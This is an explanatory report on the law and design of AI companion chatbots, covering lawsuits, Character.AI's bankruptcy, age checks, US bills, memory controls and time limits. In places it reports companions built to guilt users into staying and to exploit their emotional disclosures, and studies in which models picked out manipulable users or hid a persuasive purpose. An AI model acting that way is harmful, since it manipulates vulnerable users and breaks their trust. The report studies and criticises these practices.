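In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, partly to avoid the protection that Section 230 gives platforms. Meta blamed troubles in her life outside the app. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which did not require it to be the only cause.

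This is encouraging for people suing chatbot companies in California, where judges could use a similar test. But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and both companies said they would appeal. The design argument also works differently for a companion, because its design shows mostly in what it writes, while a jury can judge endless scrolling without reading the posts.

The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for violating the state's consumer protection law. The state attorney general brought the case and did not have to prove that Meta had caused a particular child's illness.

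### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, limits lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to punish it. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, agrees that many precedents support the company. Courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims over media that allegedly led young people to suicide or murder.

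This defence depends on chatbot output being speech. Character.AI compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Judge Conway replied that the company had to explain how its characters were similar, because games are protected for communicating ideas. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts a platform removes. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

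AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the judge was wrong not to treat chatbot output as speech, and the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The critics have a strong point, because a chatbot that explains Aristotle gives its reader ideas whether or not anyone chose the words. But constitutional protection exists largely to stop governments from silencing people, and nobody at Character.AI decided to tell a 14-year-old to stay faithful to a fictional queen. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the judge limited her ruling with the words "at this stage", which left her free to change her mind later.

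Even if the output is speech, someone must hold the right to it. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a chatbot has no constitutional rights. Character.AI could have claimed the words as its own, but that would have made it harder to deny responsibility for them. It relied instead on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller who had been allowed to argue for the rights of young men legally barred from buying beer. Goldman notes that not all courts are so receptive to listeners' rights. The argument from listeners' rights is strongest for adults who know what they have chosen, like Ayrin, the woman who asked ChatGPT for a possessive boyfriend.

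Plaintiffs and legislators often try to avoid the free-speech objection by targeting design. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's argument that age checks and filters for obscene material don't regulate speech. She argued that if the output did count as speech, the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based restrictions, and few survive it. According to AEI, Character.AI argued that Garcia wanted an order that would fundamentally alter its chatbots, which would affect what users could read.

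Calling a restriction a design rule probably won't be enough to protect it from a constitutional challenge. A useful test is whether an inspector could find a violation without judging the meaning of what the chatbot wrote. A limit on late-night notifications passes this test, as does China's requirement that a service stop when the user asks to leave. New York's restrictions on flattery, opinions and emotional appeals fail it, because a violation depends on what the message says. They are therefore much more exposed to a challenge, especially while they apply to adults who haven't been through an age check.

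A rule against training companions to prolong conversations regulates how a company builds its product, but its purpose is to change what the product writes. A 2025 decision on social media suggests that courts will examine such rules one at a time. The federal appeals court that covers California declined to block most of the state's restrictions on addictive feeds for minors, but it blocked a requirement to hide the number of "likes" by default because it considered that requirement a restriction on content.

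Lawsuits face the same problem. Transcripts are usually a family's most persuasive evidence, but the company's free-speech defence gets stronger the more the case depends on what the companion wrote.

### Regulators with general powers

Italy's data protection authority used existing data protection law to fine Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately informed them about that use, and had no effective age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. The authority had already ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023.

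The authority didn't have to prove that Replika had hurt anyone, which made its task far easier than Garcia's. But data protection law mainly governs how a company uses personal information, so Luka could still design Replika to beg adults not to leave if it had an effective age check and a valid legal basis for using their data.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. However, the commission can use them to obtain internal records that outside researchers lack.

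The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. A companion's claim that it needs the user might be deceptive if the commission could show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable users about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which might help it act on losses that a court would ignore in a negligence case. A provider would reply that anyone can avoid a companion's clingy goodbye by closing the app. That seems a good answer for most users, but not for those who have become dependent.

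The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can obtain orders that change the product. Jones cites WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and the photo app Everalbum, which both had to destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. A similar order could make a companion provider delete a model trained on what children confided to it, which an award of damages would not do. State attorneys general have comparable powers. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

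### What the Character.AI bankruptcy shows

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's chief executive blamed legal and regulatory pressure as well as operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

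The lawsuits can't fully explain Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, because the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The threat of damages may do little to deter a company in this position, since it could run out of money before any judgment.

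A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits for damages against the company, so injured people have to claim alongside its other creditors. Regulators can usually keep enforcing safety laws, though not collect money. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform on 1 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part of its bid. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims:

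$24.7 million + $20 million = $44.7 million

This is less than the reported debt, even before legal and banking fees. Unless other assets or insurance make up the difference, some creditors will not be paid in full. Plaintiffs who can also sue a solvent company such as Google are in a better position.

*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. People whom Character.AI harmed under its old owner would then generally be unable to bring claims against the new one. Buyers pay more for assets without old lawsuits attached, which benefits creditors as a group.

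The sale also transfers private conversations to a new owner. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the platform held chats from more than 21 million US accounts and that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale terms. The original agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. Delaware had registered the buyer only a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the company asked the court to keep its financial backer's identity confidential. The attorneys general also argued that the platform should not be sold without the safeguards that state companion laws require.

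After the auction, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that under-18s' accounts and data would not transfer to the buyer, which it said was committed to high safety and privacy standards. Excluding the accounts answers part of the objection, but Jones points out that deleting conversations doesn't necessarily remove what a model has learned from them, and the models are part of the sale.

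The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves the sale, the new owner will have to follow the same state companion laws but will owe Sewell Setzer's family nothing. The company has said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will shut the platform down if the court refuses and no other buyer comes forward. A shutdown would protect future users from the platform's characters, but it would also cut off people already attached to them.

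## What should happen at sign-up, and what should users be able to customise?

Lawsuits and fines usually come after a companion has hurt someone or its provider has broken a rule. A provider can act earlier, at sign-up, by finding out roughly how old the user is and explaining what the product does. Users also start customising the companion then, often by naming it and choosing a personality, and their choices can protect them or draw them in further.

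### Ways to establish a user's age

The cheapest form of age assurance is to ask for a date of birth. This barely affects the user's privacy, but a child can lie. Many children below the usual minimum age of 13 already use chatbots, sometimes with a parent's help. EFF cites research on social media in which the vast majority of under-age children with accounts had a parent's consent.

A provider can instead estimate age, for example from a photo of the user's face. Such estimates are least reliable close to the legal boundary. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate system was off by an average of about three years on a set of visa photos, so a system could easily take a 17-year-old for 20. Providers can ask anyone who looks under, say, 23 for stronger proof, but then many young adults still have to show identity documents.

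Software can also estimate age from what people write. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a September 2026 study of Reddit posts about AI companions, used the language model GPT-4o-mini to identify posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of the teenage ones, and 95% of the posts it flagged were correct. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the posts not by teenagers.

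Suppose a companion service with a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, achieved the same rates:

- It would identify 74,000 minors and miss 26,000.
- It would mistake 1.6% of the 900,000 adults, or 14,400 people, for minors.

About one in six of the people it flagged would be an adult. This figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers could not verify anyone's age, and a provider with months of conversation has more evidence than a single post. But the provider would have to analyse private conversations, including those of adults who never agreed to prove their age.

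An identity check uses a document such as a passport, or a bank's record of the customer's age. It is usually the most reliable method, though a teenager can borrow a parent's card. It also poses the greatest privacy risk, since it can link someone's legal name to sexual or confessional conversations. EFF points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank, so some adults would fail the check.

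Ambrose proposes a device-level child flag. A parent would mark the user as a child when setting up a phone or tablet, and the operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites. Those offering age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block any user who has it. Parents would do this once per device, and adults would not have to prove their age. However, the flag protects only children whose parents switch it on, and it works poorly on a shared family tablet. It also identifies the user as a child to every app that checks for it, which an unscrupulous developer could exploit.

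### What the laws and bills require

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), a law that applies from 1 January 2027, requires providers to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. The state's proposed rules would explain what these terms mean. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the rules would require more than self-declaration and restrict the use of government-issued ID. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), they would also set out when a provider has wilfully disregarded clear information that a user is a minor.

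Georgia's law also requires age estimation, but Tobey and colleagues note that it does so only to the extent justified by the risk of users reaching sexually explicit features. The requirement might therefore not cover a companion that pleaded with children to stay but never discussed sex.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill led by Senator Josh Hawley, would impose much stricter checks. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Under the text that the U.S. Congress published in May 2026, a provider would have to verify that every companion user is an adult and turn away anyone who is not. The provider could rely on government ID, or on age data from a bank, operating system or app store that had itself checked ID. It could also use "any other commercially reasonable method" that establishes adulthood with reasonable certainty. A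 typed birth date would not be enough, nor would the absence of a child flag, which doesn't show that the user is an adult.

Providers would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, restore it only after a check, and repeat the check periodically. The freeze would suddenly separate people from companions they depend on.

The U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls, and would require a parent's consent for teenagers. The bill covers most services whose main function is a chatbot, so it would apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika. Birnbaum reports that in August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a package that includes family accounts.

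| Measure | Duty to establish age | What follows for a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Estimate users' ages | A version without reward points, and with measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence |
| Georgia (from 2027) | Estimate ages in proportion to the risk of access to sexually explicit content | Extra protections |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Verify that each companion user is an adult | No access to companions, even with a parent's permission |
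| CHATBOT Act (bill) | None, but duties apply if the provider knows or should know that the user is a minor | Access with a parent's consent, or only through a family account if under 13 |

News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the CHAT Act 2.0, which would require age verification, parental controls and a notice to parents if a child expresses suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

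How accurate an age check needs to be depends on what the result is used for. If a provider in Colorado mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult gets a more restricted companion. Under the GUARD Act, the same mistake would lock the adult out until they produced better proof. In either case, a teenager mistaken for an adult would get the full adult product. A provider could reduce this risk by making the adult product safer, for example by stopping the companion from pleading with users who try to leave, and would then depend less on getting ages right.

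### The EFF's objection

EFF opposes both federal bills. It says the GUARD Act ties access to a user's real-world identity, which threatens anonymity and may deter adults from using companions. The Act's catch-all for other reasonable methods weakens this objection slightly, because it might allow providers to estimate age from a user's face without keeping a name. But a provider facing a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation would probably choose an ID check, because it is the easiest method to defend.

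EFF also complains that the GUARD Act gives parents no say. One of its examples is a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. If the storyteller counted as a companion, the bill would bar the child from using it.

Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the CHATBOT Act would lead to age checks even though it says it doesn't require them. Providers could be liable if they should have known that a user was a minor, so they would protect themselves by demanding ID or scanning faces.

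The bill does not require a provider to add an age check or to collect age data that it was not already collecting, and parents would not have to show government ID to give consent. A company that collected data to comply could not use it for anything else or keep it longer than necessary. A provider should therefore not be liable merely for having no age check, although it might be for ignoring a user who repeatedly mentioned being in ninth grade. Still, EFF is probably right that cautious companies would check ages anyway, since their lawyers could recommend it even if the law does not require it.

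EFF's other objection, about monitoring, is harder to answer. Family accounts would give parents a full record of a child's conversations, with tools to analyse it "at scale". EFF warns that these archives would attract hackers and people involved in lawsuits, and could expose a teenager during a family dispute.

### Setting expectations

Users' first few conversations with a companion may shape how they see it from then on. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions. They then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a generic chatbot, and rate it after each session. Retention was 76%, or 84 people.

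At first, participants saw Study Bot differently from their own companions. From the third week, the ratings began to converge, and people's views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the bot. The psychological effects the team measured, such as attachment, were most closely associated with how much agency people attributed to the AI (abilities such as remembering, planning and recognising emotions), how far it seemed like someone who was aware of them, and how engaged they were in the conversation.

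If users' impressions settle within about three weekly sessions, providers have only a short time in which an explanation is likely to change them, which is a good reason to treat onboarding as a critical phase. But everyone in the study already had a companion, so the results can't show how quickly newcomers become attached. They suggest that people who switch apps bring expectations that a welcome screen may not undo. The study followed reactions over time and did not compare different introductions, so it gives providers a reason to test their onboarding messages but no evidence that any particular message works.

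Most laws focus on telling users that the companion is an AI, which most users already know. In the Reddit study, users who knew this still felt guilt, obligation or grief. A provider could more usefully explain things users can't see for themselves. For example, an update may change the companion's personality overnight, the companion may forget things the user considers important, and staff or software may read the messages. If the character will claim to miss the user, the provider could explain that this is part of the fiction and let the user turn such claims off.

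Testing such an introduction would be easy, because every new user has to be shown something at sign-up. The provider could show the fuller version to a random half of new users and check a month later whether they understood the product better than the other half, felt less obliged to return, or were less upset by an update. Asking only whether they remembered the notice would show very little about whether it had protected them.

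### Should a provider ask who is lonely?

A provider could also ask new users whether they are lonely or have a mental health condition. The evidence suggests that dependence and harm are concentrated in a minority of users, so the answers might help the provider decide whom to protect. It could turn off emotional appeals for those users and watch more closely for a sharp rise in use.

A less careful company could use the same answers to decide whom to target. In Williams and Carroll's experiments, the models had to infer which simulated users they could manipulate, and a questionnaire would give them that information directly. The answers would also be valuable to others. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes adults' private conversations, and a list of users who had described themselves as depressed could have been sold with them.

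A provider that didn't ask about vulnerability at sign-up would still learn about it, because people reveal the same things in conversation. A provider that asked only once would also miss vulnerability that develops later. The 40-year-old who started with Spanish practice could truthfully have said at sign-up that he was fine. A year later, the provider would learn more from his habit of writing whenever he can't sleep than from any form.

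How a provider may use signs of a user's vulnerability therefore matters more than how it obtains them. The CHATBOT Act's limits on age data would be a good model. Under similar limits, a provider could use these signs only to protect the user, would have to delete them when it no longer needed them, and could not use them for advertising or to train the companion. Outsiders would find the ban on training hard to verify, because a model can pick up the same signals from ordinary messages.

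Companies also have a legal reason not to ask, because a recorded answer would help an injured user prove that harm was foreseeable. A duty of care could counter this by treating deliberate ignorance as a breach.

Most protections seem better applied to every user than only to those identified as vulnerable. A rule that companions must accept a goodbye helps lonely users without anyone having to identify them. Applying protections to everyone also avoids excluding people who say they are lonely, some of whom may benefit most from a companion. Screening makes more sense when a user's answer changes how the provider can help, such as when the user asks for help cutting down. Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act requires screening, and a company that wants to introduce it should first run a trial to find out whether people answer honestly and whether those flagged end up better off.

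### Control over memory

The Reddit study gives the most detailed account of how customisation can go wrong for young users. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities, narrowed them to 3,930 that teenagers had probably written and that contained usable quotations, and sorted the quotations into 53 topics. The posts described using companions for comfort and to rehearse difficult conversations, but also described dependence, neglected schoolwork and companions that drifted into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. Because the researchers searched for terms linked to attachment, distress and overuse, the study shows which problems people report, but not how common they are.

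The paper traces the sense of a mutual relationship to three features: the companion responds to what the user has just said, remembers what they have shared, and seems to be a recognisable individual. Users can often adjust the last two through memory and persona settings. Stronger memory and a more detailed persona make for a better companion, but probably also one that is harder to give up.

The paper calls for memory that users control. In practice, a user would need to be able to do five things:

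- inspect what the companion has stored about them;
- correct a mistake, or remove a detail they regret sharing;
- pause memory before a conversation they don't want it to bring up again;
- reset the relationship, for example after a friendship has turned romantic;
- end it, and have the stored memories deleted.

Inspection may be the most valuable of these because it shows users what the provider could use to influence them. Someone who found "feels guilty when leaving" in the list might see the companion's next plea to stay differently. But the list would have to include everything the system uses, not just harmless details such as birthdays and pets.

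Resetting a companion is harder to design well. For a devoted user, erasing a shared history may feel like ending a life, and a companion that begged not to be forgotten would make that feeling worse. A provider can prevent such pleas by putting the reset button on an ordinary settings page and keeping the companion out of the decision. It should also state what the reset does not erase, since clearing a companion's memory may not delete the company's logs or undo any training on them.

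The paper also recommends letting users take their data with them. Portable memories would make it easier for people to leave a provider if they stay only because their history is there. But they would also let someone who is trying to quit rebuild the same companion on another app within minutes.

The study analysed what people wrote about existing products, so its proposals remain untested. Memory controls might reduce dependence, or they might lead users to spend more time maintaining the companion. A trial could give some users all five controls and others only a delete button, then compare how attached they became and how easily they stopped using the companion.

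Lawmakers have turned to blunter limits on memory, such as the 12-hour rule in New York's S9051B. The CHATBOT Act would let parents set how many messages or how much time must pass before the chatbot deletes what a child has said from its memory. Either approach makes a long attachment less likely, but a chatbot with a short memory would also lose safety information, such as a child's peanut allergy. A better control would let families keep that information and erase the rest.

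### Persona, relationship type and intensity

A persona setting makes the companion's behaviour less of an imposition because users choose it, but they can also choose a harmful dynamic, such as a possessive boyfriend. Banning such characters for adults would mean policing fiction, but a provider can limit the jealousy to the story and keep it out of goodbyes, notifications and payments. Users who also want clingy goodbyes could switch them on separately, after the provider explains what the setting does.

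Relationship type is easier to regulate, because the user makes a clear choice that an outsider can check. If a user chooses "friend", the companion should not become a lover unless the user changes the setting. The Reddit posts describe unwanted drift, which suggests that some products don't keep to such limits. An inspector could choose "friend", hold a few hundred ordinary conversations and count how often the companion turned romantic.

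If a provider offers a slider for emotional intensity as a safeguard, the midpoint may be the wrong default. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a provider that set the slider halfway as a precaution could end up close to the setting that creates the strongest bond. The researchers assigned the level of warmth, so the trial doesn't show what happens when users choose it themselves. They might settle on a comfortable level, or keep adjusting the companion until they find it more appealing than anyone they know.

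### Defaults, and who controls them

Defaults matter because many people never change them, and those who most need a protective setting may be the least likely to look for it. The CHATBOT Act would set every control in a family account to the most protective option until a parent relaxed it. The controls cover time limits, rewards, purchases, notifications and messages the child did not prompt. If a teenager's parent consented but did not set up a family account, these settings would stay fixed.

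The meaning of "most protective" is not entirely clear. The most protective time limit is zero minutes, which would make consent pointless, so the default would depend on which options the provider chose to offer. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill would freeze product design and assume that one structure suits every chatbot. That concern is reasonable for an elaborate system of accounts but weaker for a simple default such as turning off unprompted messages.

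For adults, protective defaults interfere much less with free choice than bans do, because anyone who wants a needier companion can still have one. But the design of the settings screen can undermine these defaults. If a provider labelled one button "Let Leo remember you!" and the other "Keep Leo a stranger", most users would give up the protection before their first conversation. Plain wording would help, and so would leaving the more intense settings out of sign-up, so that users choose them only after trying the product. Providers could also apply stricter settings immediately but wait a day before applying looser ones, to protect users who ask for more intensity late at night and regret it the next morning.

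For minors, the main dispute is whether the young person or the parent should hold the controls. Colorado requires tools that the minor or a parent can use, whereas the CHATBOT Act gives the controls to parents. A parent can stop a nine-year-old who would never limit their own use, but a 17-year-old may have good reasons for privacy, especially if they are discussing a problem with a parent. Once teenagers know that a parent can read the full record, they may stop confiding or move to an app with no record and fewer safeguards.

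EFF argues that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book, so they shouldn't need it to ask an AI assistant about the same subject. This is persuasive for homework help, which the CHATBOT Act also covers, but less so for a romantic companion, because a companion, unlike a book, can learn what keeps its user awake and use that in its replies.

A more proportionate system would change with the child's age. Parents of young children could see conversations, while parents of older teenagers could set limits on purchases and late-night notifications and receive an alert only in an emergency. Teenagers would control their own memory settings and would know in advance what triggers an alert. Even emergency alerts carry risks, because some teenagers would hide suicidal thoughts to avoid triggering one, and a parent who is part of the problem may respond badly.

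The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts before their effects are studied. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how well the settings work. The National Science Foundation would have two years to study how chatbots affect children's relationships. Congress could instead require large providers to introduce the accounts for a random group of families first, and compare the children's sleep, chatbot use and willingness to seek help with those of children whose families are still waiting.

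## Do time limits and reminders work, and what is owed when a companion is withdrawn?

Choices made at sign-up may do little for someone who is still talking to a companion at three in the morning a year later, so legislators and companies have also tried to interrupt or limit conversations. The mildest measure is a notice that the companion is an AI. A break prompt suggests stopping but lets the user continue, a daily cap ends the conversation after a set time, and a night-time lock closes the service during certain hours. The strictest measure is to exclude a whole group, usually minors. Stricter measures come closer to taking the companion away altogether, which can itself cause harm.

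### What the rules require

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | All users of AI companions | State that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues |
| California's SB 243 | Users the provider knows are minors | Remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI |
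| China's Interim Measures | Users who show signs of excessive dependence | Show pop-ups stating that the content is AI-generated, and a reminder of time spent for every two hours of consecutive use |
| China's Interim Measures | Minors | Provide a "minor mode" with time limits and periodic reminders of reality |

California also requires an AI notice for users of any age if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

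The two- and three-hour reminders don't stop the conversation, and they count only continuous use. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes five times a day spends more than four hours with it but may never see a reminder, while someone who spends a single afternoon on a long adventure story will. Character.AI users average about an hour and a half a day in total, so most of them would not see a three-hour reminder.

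According to Latham & Watkins' summary, China's two-hour rule applies only when the provider notices signs of dependence. This directs the reminders at the people most likely to need them, but a provider that makes little effort to look for those signs will send few reminders.

Character.AI went much further than these reminders. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first capped their chats at two hours a day, then lowered the cap over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. The company used the daily cap only as a step towards ending open-ended chat for minors, which suggests it didn't consider a cap enough.

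### Does it help to tell people that a companion is an AI?

An AI notice could protect users who mistake a companion for a person, but few do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a notice on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began to require one. Each participant discussed a policy issue with a chatbot trying to change their mind. One group saw no notice, while another saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it.

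Almost everyone in the second group remembered the label, but it made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, how manipulative they found it or how far it shifted their opinions. Opinions shifted by about 13 points on a 100-point scale with or without the label. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

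A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This cut the shift in opinion to 6.3 points, and people rated the chatbot about 5 points colder.

These were single political conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the results may not apply to someone who has confided in a companion for a year. But the results suggest that a notice works better when it gives people information they don't already have. A companion provider might have to disclose, for instance, that it tunes the companion's warmth to keep subscribers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a notice could lose its effect with repetition, and that its truthfulness depends on the company that writes it.

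Some researchers think reminders could make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to create closeness, so a reminder might lead people to confide more and become more attached. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, reports that the researchers also worry that these disclosures lack the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

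A reminder could also hurt an isolated person by reminding them that their only source of support isn't human. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a suicidal user might want to leave this reality to join the companion in its own. They cite a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

The paper reports no experiment, so these are hypotheses. The British label did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. This is weak evidence against the idea that reminders strengthen attachment, although those participants had hardly any attachment to strengthen. The concern about timing seems better founded. A notice that interrupts someone describing a bereavement will feel very different from one that appears during a word game. New York's three hours is a maximum interval, so a provider could send the reminder early, during a calm part of the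 conversation, instead of in the middle of a crisis.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a different kind of warning. A second AI model checked the replies people received from ChatGPT or Claude, and a browser extension warned them about problematic ones, so each warning could tell the user something new. But the checking model can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and the study does not establish whether people would still pay attention once the novelty wore off.

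### Do caps reduce heavy use?

A time limit, unlike a reminder, works whether or not the user reads it. ITIF objects that government limits override parents, add compliance costs and push companies towards age checks. It expects First Amendment lawsuits and predicts that children will open extra accounts or borrow someone else's. It also thinks companies should decide for themselves whether to send break reminders, as streaming services do when they ask whether anyone is still watching.

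The streaming comparison isn't very convincing. A streaming service has a reason to ask whether anyone is still there, since it may be playing films to an empty room. A companion mostly replies when somebody writes, so its provider has less reason to ask. The prediction that children will evade limits is more plausible, and the closest large test of it comes from video games.

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, it reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion Chinese accounts. They found no fall in heavy play after the 2019 rule took effect, defining heavy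 play as at least four hours a day on six days of the week. A check on the 2021 rule gave a similar result.

This finding weakens the case for caps less than it seems to. The records did not show players' ages, so a fall among minors could have gone unnoticed among the much larger number of adults. The data also came from only one part of the games industry. In 2022, a Chinese games industry body reported that about three-quarters of young players played for less than three hours a week. The industry was under government pressure and had a strong incentive to report success, but both findings could be true if the rules restrained ordinary teenagers and not the heaviest players, or if some children had moved to adults' accounts.

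From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) found that the ban had practically no effect on teenagers' internet use, and parliament voted to abolish it in 2021.

Companions differ from games in ways that could make a cap more or less effective. A teenager can enjoy the same game on a parent's account, but a companion's memories stay with the original account, so switching accounts means starting over with a companion that lacks them. This should make a cap harder to evade for someone who is already attached, and more painful. On the other hand, China could link its gaming limits to a national identity system, while an American cap on companion apps would leave teenagers free to use general-purpose chatbots or models that run on their own computers. The gaming research also measured hours, whereas a cap on companion use is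 meant to leave people better off.

Limits may also be useful for reasons unrelated to addiction. The Senate Commerce Committee, in its summary of the CHATBOT Act, justifies time and memory limits partly by the risk of "chatbot drift" in prolonged conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. Limiting the length of a single conversation would therefore protect even users who had full control over their time. It would also be much less intrusive than a daily cap, because users could start a new conversation straight away.

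### Are minutes a good measure of dependence?

Caps and break prompts use time spent as a sign of dependence, but why someone uses a chatbot may matter more. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 American adults in August 2024 why they used AI. A year later, they measured problematic use in the same people, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life.

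People with stronger motives for using AI, including practical ones such as learning, tended to report more problems a year later. Problematic use was most closely linked to emotional use, meaning turning to AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties. The correlation was 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.44 for how often people used AI. In separate analyses, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problems, and frequency of use accounted for 22%.

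The true gap is probably smaller. The team measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the two measures overlap because using AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness raises the problem score. The frequency scale stopped at "multiple times per day", so it could not distinguish two-minute chats from whole evenings of use. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problem scale. Frequency still mattered among people with similar motives, so a provider shouldn't ignore it.

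Failed attempts to stop, or use that has spread into normal sleeping hours, would distinguish dependence from heavy use better than a daily total. Suppose two people each talk to a companion for two hours a day. One is writing a detective story with it and stops when a friend calls. The other opens it whenever he feels anxious, and has tried to cut down and failed. A one-hour cap would spoil the first person's hobby and might leave the second just as dependent on the remaining hour.

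A provider can count minutes without reading users' messages, which helps protect their privacy, but to learn why someone is talking it has to ask them or analyse what they write. A reasonable compromise would be to ask users how things are going when their time rises sharply or shifts towards late at night. The provider could then offer limits to people who want help cutting down.

ITIF objects to calling chatbot use an "addiction". The word does suggest more than researchers have established, but a person can need help controlling a habit whether or not it meets a medical definition.

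### What happens when a companion disappears

People who depend most on a companion are also the most likely to be hurt by a sudden limit on it. No trial has randomly taken companions away from people attached to them, so the evidence comes mainly from what users wrote after companies changed or closed a service.

In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from Replika. The companions kept their names and chat histories, but users described them as "cold" and "a different person". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research in which users experienced the change as equivalent to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. In March 2023, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

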